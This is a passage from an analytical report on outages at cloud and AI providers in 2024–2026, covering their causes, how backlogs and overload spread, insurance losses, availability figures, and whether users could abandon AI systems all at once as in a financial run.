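| AWS, October 2025 | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min | Overload and backlogs |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min | Restarts and a login backlog |

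The AWS outage began late on 19 October in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program that updates network addresses for the DynamoDB database interfered with each other. One was running late and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. Neither customers nor AWS's own services could make new connections to it until engineers corrected the record by hand.

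EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, keeps a temporary record called a lease for each physical machine and relies on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. The leases ran out during the fault. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no set procedure for it. After nearly two hours, engineers limited new requests and restarted some of the machines that handled the leases, which cleared the queue.

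That recovery created another backlog, of network settings for new servers. New servers whose settings hadn't arrived failed automatic health checks, and AWS's systems took working equipment out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removal. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and the AI search service Perplexity also failed.

A backlog can take a long time to clear when a service has little spare capacity. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 80. After a 10-minute outage, 800 requests are waiting. The service has room for only 20 extra requests a minute, so it needs 40 minutes to catch up. If it normally receives 95 a minute, 950 are waiting and it can clear only 5 a minute, which takes 190 minutes. Each minute of outage then requires 19 minutes of catching up, because the service has 19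 times as much normal work as spare capacity. The support desk's reliance ratio is 19 for the same reason.

Retries can stop a service from catching up after a fault. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 80. If impatient users send every request twice, it receives 160, and the queue grows by 60 a minute even though the original fault is over. This continues until users give up or the operator turns some of them away. The service then has two stable states, one working and one jammed, like the markets that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe.

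Something similar happened at Google when it restarted the checking program in its largest regions. Many copies started together and overloaded the database they all needed. Google had not built in the usual remedy, which is for each copy to wait a random and lengthening time before it tries again. At Cloudflare, ten minutes after the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and retries began to slow the page where customers manage their accounts. The page recovered about 50 minutes later, when engineers added capacity.

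Backlogs can also delay recovery at organisations that did not cause the fault. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover from the CrowdStrike crash, longer than its main rivals, and cancelled about 7,000 flights. Its chief executive said that a crew-tracking program could not process the huge number of changes that followed the shutdown.

### How healthy equipment came to fail

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft lost much of Microsoft 365, the office software that includes Outlook email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The cause was a bug in a July update. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bug could exhaust a server's processor and memory under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they concentrated on less powerful machines, while the bug was worse on newer ones.

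Three ordinary events then coincided. Microsoft (2026) lists maintenance that had reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic onto the servers that handle email, and the busiest hours of the North American day. Microsoft had earlier said that nearly 14% of capacity was missing because of an unrelated issue the day before, so its explanation changed slightly within a week.

Whenever a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then hit the same bug. With 14% of servers out, each of the others carries about 16% more traffic than usual, and with half out, each carries double. Each failure therefore made the next more likely, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

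Waiting traffic swamped the servers again as soon as they came back. The July update was also too old for Microsoft's normal tools to undo quickly, so engineers had to write a new one. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) says the outage lasted nearly 24 hours, while Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026) says it lasted more than 24. Haranas also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected, but as users of Microsoft's software, which doesn't mean their models stopped working.

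Microsoft's servers all had the same bug, so this was partly a common-mode failure. A power cut at one of Google's London data centres on 20 October 2026 is a clearer case of a fault harming equipment that didn't have it. Google divides its London region into three zones so that customers can move from one to another if something breaks. According to Google Cloud (2026), an underground cable failed while a second power line was down for repairs. The backup generators didn't start because their control system detected voltage on the disconnected line. When the batteries ran out, one zone lost power.

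Google's systems and its customers' systems then moved work to the other two zones, which still had power. The extra work used up those zones' computing capacity, and requests across the region slowed or failed. Some customers who had paid for a backup in another zone couldn't use it because there wasn't enough capacity left. The disruption lasted about six hours, and Haranas names Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds Bank among the businesses affected.

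This counts as contagion under the test for banks, because customers in the zones with power would mostly have been fine if customers from the zone that lost power hadn't moved there. Some services also failed because they needed components in the zone that lost power. Each customer's backup would have been adequate if only that customer had moved, but there wasn't enough spare capacity for everyone who did. This is much like the limit that Acemoglu and colleagues derived for banks.

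In the June 2025 outage, retries spread the fault on a smaller scale. Devices that had lost their connection to Cloudflare's security service kept trying to register again, which put extra load on several Cloudflare locations, including São Paulo and Atlanta. Cloudflare moved ordinary website traffic elsewhere, but some of it got stuck, and visitors to other customers' websites saw delays or errors.

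### How close is this to forced selling?

An overload works like a fire sale. Each user has a good reason to retry or move, but together they use up the spare capacity they all need. In the same way, each bank in a fire sale has a good reason to sell, but together the banks use up other investors' willingness to buy. Both processes reinforce themselves past a threshold, which is lower when there is less spare capacity or less willingness to buy.

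But an overload is much easier to stop than a wave of selling in a securities market. AWS limited incoming requests, and Google slowed its restarts and gave priority to certain customers in London. In each case, one company ran the equipment and could refuse work. No single company can do that in a securities market, although an exchange can halt trading for a while. Equipment also recovers fully when the load falls, whereas a bank that has sold assets at a low price has lost the money.

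The surges these companies describe also hit their own equipment, not a rival's. They show that customers of one cloud can harm one another, but they are not evidence that one company's failure would overload its competitors. Such an overload would be the more worrying case for AI, because a large provider's customers might all try to move to the few that remain.

### What kept the damage within bounds

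Most of these outages lasted hours, and much of the delayed work got done afterwards. GitLab's *Incident Review* of the Google outage shows that the software company was working through its delayed jobs about two hours after the fault began. AWS cleared several of its backlogs by the following afternoon. Delta's passengers fared worse, because an airline can't make up a missed flight by running it days later.

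Barriers inside the systems also limited the harm. At AWS, servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but customers couldn't start new ones. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. During the June outage, Cloudflare's basic services for finding and delivering websites stayed up because they didn't need Workers KV.

Faults crossed between regions in ways that customers could hardly have foreseen. Some users of Redshift, another AWS database, couldn't run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up their accounts in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate customers. Engineers had designed it to work around the account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system kept responding with wrong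 information.

A fallback can also depend on the service it is meant to replace. During the AWS outage, some callers to businesses using Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre software, got a busy tone, and some agents couldn't sign in. A support desk that ran its phones on Connect and its AI system in the same AWS region could have lost both, however many trained staff it had kept. In the Google outage, some customers couldn't tell what was wrong because their monitoring tools ran on Google's cloud and failed with it.

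In most cases, engineers could also undo the fault fairly quickly by restoring an old file or switching off new code. Microsoft's outage lasted longer partly because they couldn't do this. Physical damage is even harder to reverse. In March 2026, drone strikes hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports that further drone activity disrupted the region's data centres weeks later, forcing customers to move their work elsewhere.

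### What the outages cost, and who paid

The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike crash comes from Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages. It calculated that the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, lost 5.4 billion dollars directly. Together those companies take in roughly 50 billion dollars a day, so the loss was about a tenth of one day's revenue. The figure comes from a model rather than company accounts, and such models can miss how uneven the losses are. Parametrix put the airlines' share at 860 million dollars, while Delta alone said it had lost about 500 million.

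Multiplying an hourly cost by the length of an outage gives a less reliable estimate. Haranas cites an average cost of 1.85 million dollars an hour for a serious outage, from a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. At that rate, Microsoft's 24-hour outage would have cost an average firm more than 44 million dollars. But a firm that catches up on its email the next day hasn't lost a full day's output, so the cost per hour may fall as more of the work gets done later. It can also rise if customers leave or deadlines pass.

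Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the losses it estimated from the CrowdStrike outage, or 0.5 to 1.1 billion dollars, because many large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policies had low limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated the insured loss worldwide at 0.4 to 1.5 billion dollars. For the AWS outage, it estimated 38 to 581 million dollars. The top of that range is 15 times the bottom, so even specialists' estimates were very uncertain in the first days.

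Estimates for the Microsoft outage vary just as much. CyberCube's preliminary analysis put the insured loss most likely under 100 million dollars, with an upper bound of 350 million, according to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*. Howard (2026) reports other estimates as high as 700 million in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*. These figures cover only insured losses, so calculating the share of the damage insurers will bear would also require an estimate of the total.

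Recamara (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*, expects payouts to depend on whether a policy covers failures that nobody caused on purpose, and on its waiting period, the number of hours that must pass before cover begins. A policy with an eight-hour waiting period that pays only for later losses would pay nothing for the Google and Cloudflare outages, which ended sooner. It would cover the last six and a half hours of the AWS outage and about 16 hours of Microsoft's, and the insured firm would absorb the rest. Even where cover applies, Daly (2026), in *Why Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies*, expects complex disputes over how much business a firm lost.

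Insurance for failures at AI providers may be thinner still. An insurer can pay for a fire because few of its customers have fires on the same day, but an outage at a large provider would bring claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore consider losses from the failure of an outside model provider uninsurable for now and advise insurers to exclude them. Firms whose insurers follow that advice would have to pay for such losses from their own buffers.

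## What happens when the AI services themselves go down?

The cloud outages disrupted AI services through equipment and software that other companies ran, but AI services also fail through faults of their own. On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known chatbots failed within about 80 minutes of one another. Anthropic's Claude failed first, then Grok, which SpaceX owns through its subsidiary xAI, and then OpenAI's ChatGPT, along with the company's programming tool Codex.

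The times in the table are in UTC and come from the companies' notices and statements, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, WIRED and other outlets.

| Service | Began | Ended | Length | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
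| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min | A "routing error" |

Not everyone lost service for the whole of these periods. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's incident log, shows that by 15:25 only two Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, were still failing. OpenAI told WIRED that it had a fix in place by about 15:17, but its own log listed the incident as open until 16:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second spell of errors.

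Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the incident records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. If OpenAI's first fix worked for most people, the overlap was 34 minutes.

Suppose the support desk had been using Opus 5, with ChatGPT as its fallback. Claude was failing for 173 minutes. The fallback would have worked for the first 80, and after that the desk would have had neither service for between 34 and 93 minutes. The second provider would therefore have removed between about half and four-fifths of the desk's downtime, although much of the coverage treated the day as proof that a second provider is no protection.

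### Why did three services fail together?

No company has linked the outages. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare said its services were operating normally. Some reports blamed a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no such outage in Microsoft's outage history. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, noted that Anthropic had found the cause of its outage but not disclosed it, and that xAI had published no cause beyond the Memphis outage. OpenAI's status page marks its incident as having a published write-up, and OpenAI told the press that the routing error was the cause.

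The overlap could be a coincidence, though at first sight that seems unlikely. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over the 90 days to 4 September, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for the Claude website. If the two failed independently, they would be down together for 0.36% × 0.6% of the time, which is less than three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September they were down together for at least 34 minutes.

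But that calculation assumes outages are spread evenly around the clock, and they probably cluster when Americans start work. OpenAI had outages that began at 14:44 UTC on 23 July and at 13:20 on 30 July, both weekday mornings in the United States. July had 23 weekdays, so OpenAI had an outage on at least one weekday morning in twelve that month. If July was typical, a separate ChatGPT failure on a morning when the other two were already down would be unlucky but not extraordinary.

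Shared computing capacity is a plausible link between the Claude and Grok outages. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using it by June. After the outage, SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Claude's trouble began within minutes of Grok's, and its users got server-overload errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), an automated summary. A provider that suddenly lost part of its computing power would produce such errors. Claude also recovered 51 minutes before Grok, which makes sense if Anthropic could move work to its other suppliers.

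None of this is confirmed. SpaceX did not name the partners or say whether the fault was at Colossus 1. Anthropic didn't mention an outside supplier, although on 28 August it had blamed an "upstream cloud provider" for a different problem. Still, a link through Memphis seems more likely than not. It would mean that two competitors shared infrastructure, and that customers could have known this only from news of the deal.

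Nothing public connects OpenAI to Memphis, so ChatGPT's failure needs another explanation. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which fits the timing, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. But IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports "page not found" errors and failed logins, which point to misdirected requests more than to a shortage of capacity.

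The extra load may also have been small. Reports on Downdetector, a website where people report outages, peaked at about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok, compared with more than 35,000 for ChatGPT. If reports are roughly proportional to users, ChatGPT's load would have risen by only about 7% even if every Claude and Grok user had switched to it. The increase could have been much larger for Codex, because programmers' agents use far more computing power than people who chat.

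The best sign that users did move is a sharp rise in failures and complaints for Google's Gemini between about 14:45 and 15:15, which Tauschek cites from outside monitoring data reported by Ars Technica. That is almost exactly the 34 minutes in which OpenAI says its routing error lasted. Google logged no incident, and an unidentified network fault could have caused the rise, but it is what one would expect if people who couldn't reach ChatGPT tried Gemini next. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed on the same day. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Perplexity, on its site, attributed its failure to a surge in requests.

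The test for contagion is whether ChatGPT would have stayed up if Claude and Grok had. OpenAI could answer that by publishing how many requests it received between 13:23 and 14:43 and how that compares with an ordinary Thursday. If the number was normal, users switching from Claude and Grok didn't cause ChatGPT's outage.

### Faults that providers cause themselves

When providers explain their outages, the cause is often a change they made to their own systems. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's API (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models) failed for more than four hours. By OpenAI's account at the time, engineers had installed a new monitoring tool on every server. The tool made each server send demanding requests to the control system that manages them all, and each request took more computing work as the number of servers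 grew. OpenAI had tested the tool on a small group of servers without problems, but on the largest groups it overwhelmed the control system.

Two things made this outage worse. Servers had saved the network addresses of the services they needed, so they kept working for a while after the control system failed. As a result, the tool reached more servers before anyone noticed a problem. Engineers then needed the control system to remove the tool, but it was too overloaded to respond until they cut off other traffic and added capacity.

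The outage of 25 July 2026 was shorter, but it happened twice. OpenAI (2026) explains that a configuration update sent requests along routes that didn't suit the version of an internal service then in use. The service could no longer fetch user data, so logins failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers undid the update after 51 minutes and blocked the deployment system from applying it again. The block failed because of a bug in that system, which automatically reinstalled the update an hour and a half later, causing another 34 minutes of errors.

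OpenAI had at least three other notable outages that month. On 14 July, it accidentally concentrated web traffic on a small part of its capacity, which then overloaded. On 23 July, according to OpenAI, an infrastructure supplier's network maintenance went wrong and disrupted traffic in one region. Service recovered after three and a half hours, but then the supplier's automatic defences against attacks caused a second disruption that lasted until the afternoon. On 30 July, OpenAI ran out of capacity for some ChatGPT conversations.

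Overload can also spread inside a provider, much as it did between Google's London zones. ChatGPT reads login data from several copies of a database. OpenAI describes an outage in which one copy failed, its traffic moved to the others, and services that got no answer kept retrying. Errors peaked at about 18% of requests, and the outage lasted 53 minutes.

OpenAI publishes more of these accounts than most providers, so having more of them doesn't show that it is less reliable than its rivals. Microsoft's engineers see a similar pattern in their own generative AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents, and that the time needed to contain them differed significantly from the time needed in other cloud services.

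### What availability figures count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the share of time their services were available. Notebookcheck collected the figures for the 90 days to 4 September 2026, and the last column converts them into hours.

| Service | Reported availability | Hours lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| Codex | 100% | 0 |
| Claude website | 99.4% | 13.0 |
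| Claude's API | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 |

The API figures matter most for a company whose own software calls the models, and they differ by a factor of eight. A support desk that sent its cases through Claude's API would have lost nearly 11 hours of service in the quarter, or about 43 hours a year at the same rate.

These figures are much less exact than they look. Codex has a perfect score, yet OpenAI itself reported errors for Codex users on 23 July, 25 July and 3 September, all within the 90 days. The score is perfect partly because OpenAI averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error. The database outage shows how much averaging can matter. It lasted 53 minutes, but at most 18% of requests failed at any moment. A provider that weighted the time by the share of failed requests would count less than 10 minutes, even though a customer whose requests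 all failed would have lost the full 53.

Providers also judge for themselves how serious an incident is. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows that OpenAI classed its part in the events of 3 September as "minor". Downdetector received tens of thousands of complaints that day. Researchers have begun to build independent records. The largest in this report, *AIDA* (2026), lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers.

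Silent failures don't appear in availability figures. Anthropic's 2025 routing error went on for 30 days before the company released a fix, whereas a year later the Claude website was down for 13 hours in a full quarter.

The share of misdirected requests, which started at 0.8%, was also a poor guide to how many users were affected. According to Anthropic's postmortem, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected while the fault lasted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. Some users therefore got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing, which is one reason their complaints seemed inconsistent.

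### What people do when the AI disappears

Outages give researchers an unusual chance to measure dependence because users don't choose when a provider's servers fail. If people do less of some kind of work during an outage than at similar times without one, the loss of AI is probably the reason.

The best-known studies look at the stock market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compares trading during ChatGPT outages with normal trading. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to a summary by SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news and for those whose big shareholders trade often, cases in which an investor would most want a quick reading of a document. Prices also moved less in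 response to trades, which suggests that it was well-informed investors who traded less.

A 6% drop is a large effect for a chatbot that was less than a year old. It measures only the trading that depended on AI and that people couldn't do another way in time, so the total share that depended on AI could be larger. Volume would fall by 6% if 6% of trading relied on ChatGPT and nobody had a substitute, or if 30% relied on it and four-fifths of those traders had a substitute. An outage of one provider would have the same effect in both markets, but an outage of every provider could reduce volume five times as much in the second.

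Small investors seem to have followed ChatGPT closely. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that their trades began to match the AI's view of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, and stopped matching it during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages during American trading hours to test whether AI leads small investors to make the same trades, and concluded that it creates a new risk for the whole market. If so, outages may not be a loss for the market, because they interrupt this herding as well as a useful service.

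Some professional investors depend on AI more than others. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned risk-adjusted returns 2 to 4% a year higher than those that didn't, and used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. Hedge funds therefore also had the most to lose when AI services went down, as the comparison with leverage would predict.

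AIDA matched its list of outages with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It looked at bots that profit from small price differences or from the order of transactions. During AI outages, people released less new trading code, but the bots already running traded as usual. Contracts that other programs create automatically also appeared at the normal rate, so a general slowdown on the blockchain can't explain the drop in new code.

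Any estimate of the damage from an outage should distinguish companies that use AI to write their software from companies whose software calls an AI model each time a customer writes in. The first kind loses some development work, which it can often make up later, while the second loses the service itself. Both may spend the same amount on AI, and both would count as heavy users in a survey.

A government ban also gave researchers a rare chance to study programmers who lost access to an AI service. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days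 before the ban and the four after it.

The ban had no clear effect on the total output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban began, and the quality of their work rose too, but the effect then faded. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers from ChatGPT that they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

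The ban's apparently small effect on Italy's programmers is a poor guide to what would happen to a software team today if its coding agents stopped. Programmers could still use GitHub's AI assistant, Claude and Google's Bard, and there are signs that Italians quickly turned to software that hides a user's location. ChatGPT was also much weaker in April 2023 than current models, and far fewer programmers had built their working day around AI.

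*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) covers a longer period and points the other way. It compared countries that had access to ChatGPT with countries whose governments banned it, and found that access increased code uploads, projects and active developers per 100,000 people. Countries that ban ChatGPT, such as China and Russia, differ from the others in many ways, and the statistical methods can only partly correct for this. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that natural experiments among programmers show modest gains overall, and cites an estimate that AI increased code changes by 2.4%.

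These experiments put the direct effect of losing one AI service at a few per cent of activity, at least in 2023 and for outages of hours or days. They can't show what happens in a long outage, after people have used up the work they can do without AI. They also don't cover jobs where AI has replaced staff, such as those on the support desk, because investors and programmers in 2023 mostly used AI to speed up work they already knew how to do.

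### How many users had a fallback?

There seems to be no published count of how many people or firms had a working fallback on 3 September, but the Cambridge survey of financial firms gives indirect evidence. Google's Gemini was the only one of the four big services that didn't confirm an outage that day, and 57% of the surveyed firms used Google's models. Some of the other 43% could have turned to a smaller provider or a model on their own computers, while many of the 57% may never have tested Gemini as a replacement.

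Ticong suggests removing the main model from a workflow to test whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. A firm that does this on a quiet day learns whether it can switch to another provider, but not whether that provider could cope if everyone switched at once. Tauschek therefore also wants firms' software to limit its own retries, which would ease the load on whichever provider is still working.

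## Could users abandon an AI system all at once after one failure?

Users normally return to an AI service as soon as an outage ends. They might stay away much longer if a failure made them doubt the answers they had already received, and a mass departure could itself cause harm. In a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti and colleagues argue that a flaw in a widely used AI system could set off a run in financial markets.

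### From trust to a rush for the exit

Cecchetti and colleagues list five sources of financial crises: institutions promise cash at short notice while holding assets they can't sell quickly, many institutions face the same risk, they lend to one another, some vital services have very few suppliers, and borrowing magnifies booms and slumps. They then consider which of 11 features of today's AI make each source worse. They judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI systems worsens all five, while the concentration of providers and the similarity of their models worsen four each. These are the judgements of four economists, not measurements, and they leave out how large each risk is, so, as the economists point out, a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four.

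In one account, a run on an AI system begins with good results. When AI outperforms people in calm times, investors trust it more, take bigger risks on its advice and give it tasks that nobody designed it for. Because it learned from past data, it may also underestimate rare disasters. When someone discovers an error, investors who had never examined the assets AI chose for them all want to do so at once, much as lenders suddenly start checking debt they used to accept unseen. Those who can't wait for the results sell.

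In this argument, investors rush to exit the positions they took on the AI's advice, but they don't necessarily stop using the AI. A fund could sell every bond an AI system recommended and still use the system to write its letters. News that disasters are more likely than the AI estimated would be enough to start this rush, even if no disaster had happened.

Cecchetti and colleagues compare hidden reliance on AI with the position of the insurer AIG in 2008. AIG's trading partners couldn't see how much it owed others, so they hurried to close their contracts when it got into trouble. If investors don't know which portfolios depend on a faulty model, they may likewise sell some portfolios that don't use it.

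### Trust earned on ordinary days

Firms may also be judging AI by how it performs on ordinary days rather than in crises. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) estimates that financial institutions try to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care most about survival on the remaining day, when a crisis looms. Users come to trust an AI system on the 999 days, but its mistakes matter most on the other one, which it has learned least about. Danielsson calls this wrong-way risk.

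Danielsson's figure implies that most firms have never seen their AI system face such a day. If each of the roughly 250 trading days in a year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being extreme, a system has a 78% chance of encountering no extreme days in its first year and a 37% chance of encountering none in its first four. An excellent record may therefore contain no information about how the system would behave in a crisis.

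Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, liken banks' growing reliance on AI to the Peter principle, by which organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. A bank that is happy with how its AI system handles simple tasks gives it harder ones, and eventually one that is too hard. They argue that more data wouldn't solve the problem, because each crisis differs in its details. Politicians and central bankers often don't know in advance how they will respond, so an AI system has no record of their response to learn from.

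People have much the same problem. Few bankers have worked through several crises, and banks' risk models before 2008 also relied on data from calm years. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that AI may help firms think through disasters that haven't happened yet. The wrong-way argument therefore doesn't show that people would do better than AI in a crisis. It is strongest against firms that take a good record on ordinary days as proof that a system will cope with extreme ones.

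### Leaving because others leave

In a run, each person gains more by leaving, or loses more by staying, when others leave. Some people may then leave something that would have been sound if everyone had stayed. A thousand customers who drop a product because it is bad are not in a run.

Danielsson and Uthemann show how this works with a simple game in which each investor decides whether to stay or run. An investor who runs gets 0. Staying costs c and earns b only if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, which measures the financial system's resilience. Nobody knows θ exactly, and each investor has a slightly different estimate of it.

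Suppose b is 10 and c is 4, so staying earns 6 in normal times and loses 4 in a crisis. An investor torn between staying and running treats every share of others running, from none to all, as equally likely, so the chance that the share is below θ is θ. Staying is therefore worth 10θ − 4 on average, which is zero when θ is 0.4. In general, investors run whenever θ is below c/b. In this example, they would bring down a system that could have survived losing 39% of them.

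AI gives investors more accurate estimates of θ. The threshold stays at 0.4, but investors near it act more alike, so almost everyone runs or almost no one does. AI systems also tend to rely on the same data. If that shared information is precise enough compared with what each investor knows privately, the same θ can lead to either a run or calm, and a public announcement can decide which.

The third change is speed, and it moves the threshold itself. Suppose AI investors always get out in time, while people who try to leave succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, the threshold becomes

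θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

With p at one half, the threshold is 0.2 when all the investors are people, 0.3 when half are AI systems and 0.4 when all are. A system that could survive losing a quarter of its investors would be safe in the first case but not in the other two. Faster investors do more damage to those they leave behind, which gives everyone a stronger reason to leave early.

These results follow from assuming that AI behaves like a perfectly rational investor. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested how AI systems actually play a similar game. Investors in a simulated fund had to decide whether to take their money out before the fund's project finished, and early withdrawals hurt those who stayed, as in a bank run. Some investors were simple programs that learned by trial and error (Q-learning), and others were language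 models that reasoned about the choice.

The trial-and-error programs and the language models both withdrew when the project was obviously weak and stayed when it was obviously strong. Between these extremes, theory allows either a full run or none. The trial-and-error programs settled on a sharp cut-off between withdrawing and staying. The language models had identical instructions but formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so only some withdrew. This counts against the fear that copies of one model will always act in unison. But when each language model received slightly different private information about the project, their beliefs converged and they behaved as the theory predicts.

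The trial-and-error programs behaved worse once the project could default, withdrawing too often even when staying would have paid better on average. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a rare bad loss makes the program avoid staying, so it seldom learns that staying usually pays better. Default risk had almost no effect on the language models. The result shows that one kind of AI investor can overreact to a few failures. But it concerns AI systems that abandon a fund, and people who abandon AI may behave quite differently.

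### Which users would gain by leaving first?

A support desk that relies on an AI provider has little reason to fear being the last customer to leave. If others go, the provider's servers become less busy and the desk may get faster answers. Meanwhile, rivals take on more customers, which makes switching to them less attractive. Departures from an AI service therefore tend to discourage further departures, unlike withdrawals from a bank, which encourage more. This could change over months if the provider lost so much income that it retired the model or closed. The remaining customers would then have to move anyway, with less control over the timing.

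The condition for a run holds most clearly for financial positions. Suppose ten funds own the same bonds because the same AI system rated them safe, and the system turns out to have overlooked a risk. The bonds are now worth 97 to a fund that keeps them until the borrower repays, and each fund that sells pushes the price down by 1. A fund that sells alone gets 96, so it does better to hold. But if the other nine sell, the price falls to 88, and a fund with debts may have to sell too to satisfy its lenders. It would then get 87, so it would have done better to sell first for 96.

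A fund with no debts, whose investors can't withdraw their money, could ignore the price and collect its 97. The run depends on ordinary borrowing or on investors who can withdraw. The AI system causes the funds to own the same bonds and discover the same mistake on the same day.

Legal liability could also create a run, because judges often look at what others in a profession do when they decide whether someone was careless. Suppose a hospital saves 10 a year by using AI to read scans. While most hospitals use the same system, the hospital has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that costs 200, an average of 4 a year. After a publicised error, many hospitals stop using the system, and the chance rises to 10% for those that keep it, an average of 20 a year. The hospital is better off keeping the system if most others do and dropping it if many don't, even if the system reads scans as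 well as before. Cecchetti and colleagues note that it isn't settled who is legally responsible for what AI systems do, which makes it hard to tell how common such cases are.

Shared standards can also lead users to abandon an AI system all at once. A garage may prepare its repair estimates with an AI tool because the big insurers accept them without further checks. If the insurers stop accepting the tool's estimates, the garage has to give it up, however accurate it is. The insurers may influence one another too, since none wants to be the last to rely on a tool the others have rejected.

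An AI failure could also start a run on a bank. Danielsson argues that a missing payment looks like a technical fault on a calm day, but suggests the bank has run out of money on a day when investors are frightened. His examples of such days are 16 March 2020, when the pandemic sent investors rushing for cash, and 1 October 2008, soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. He is writing about cyber attacks, but a bank whose payments stopped because its AI provider was down would face the same suspicion. The people running would be depositors and trading partners, who may never have used the AI system.

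### How people gain and lose trust in AI

Whether people would leave after one failure depends partly on how they react to mistakes, and classic experiments suggest they react strongly. In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Ibrahim and colleagues say researchers came to call this "algorithm aversion", and they treat it as the opposite failure to relying on a system too much. Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

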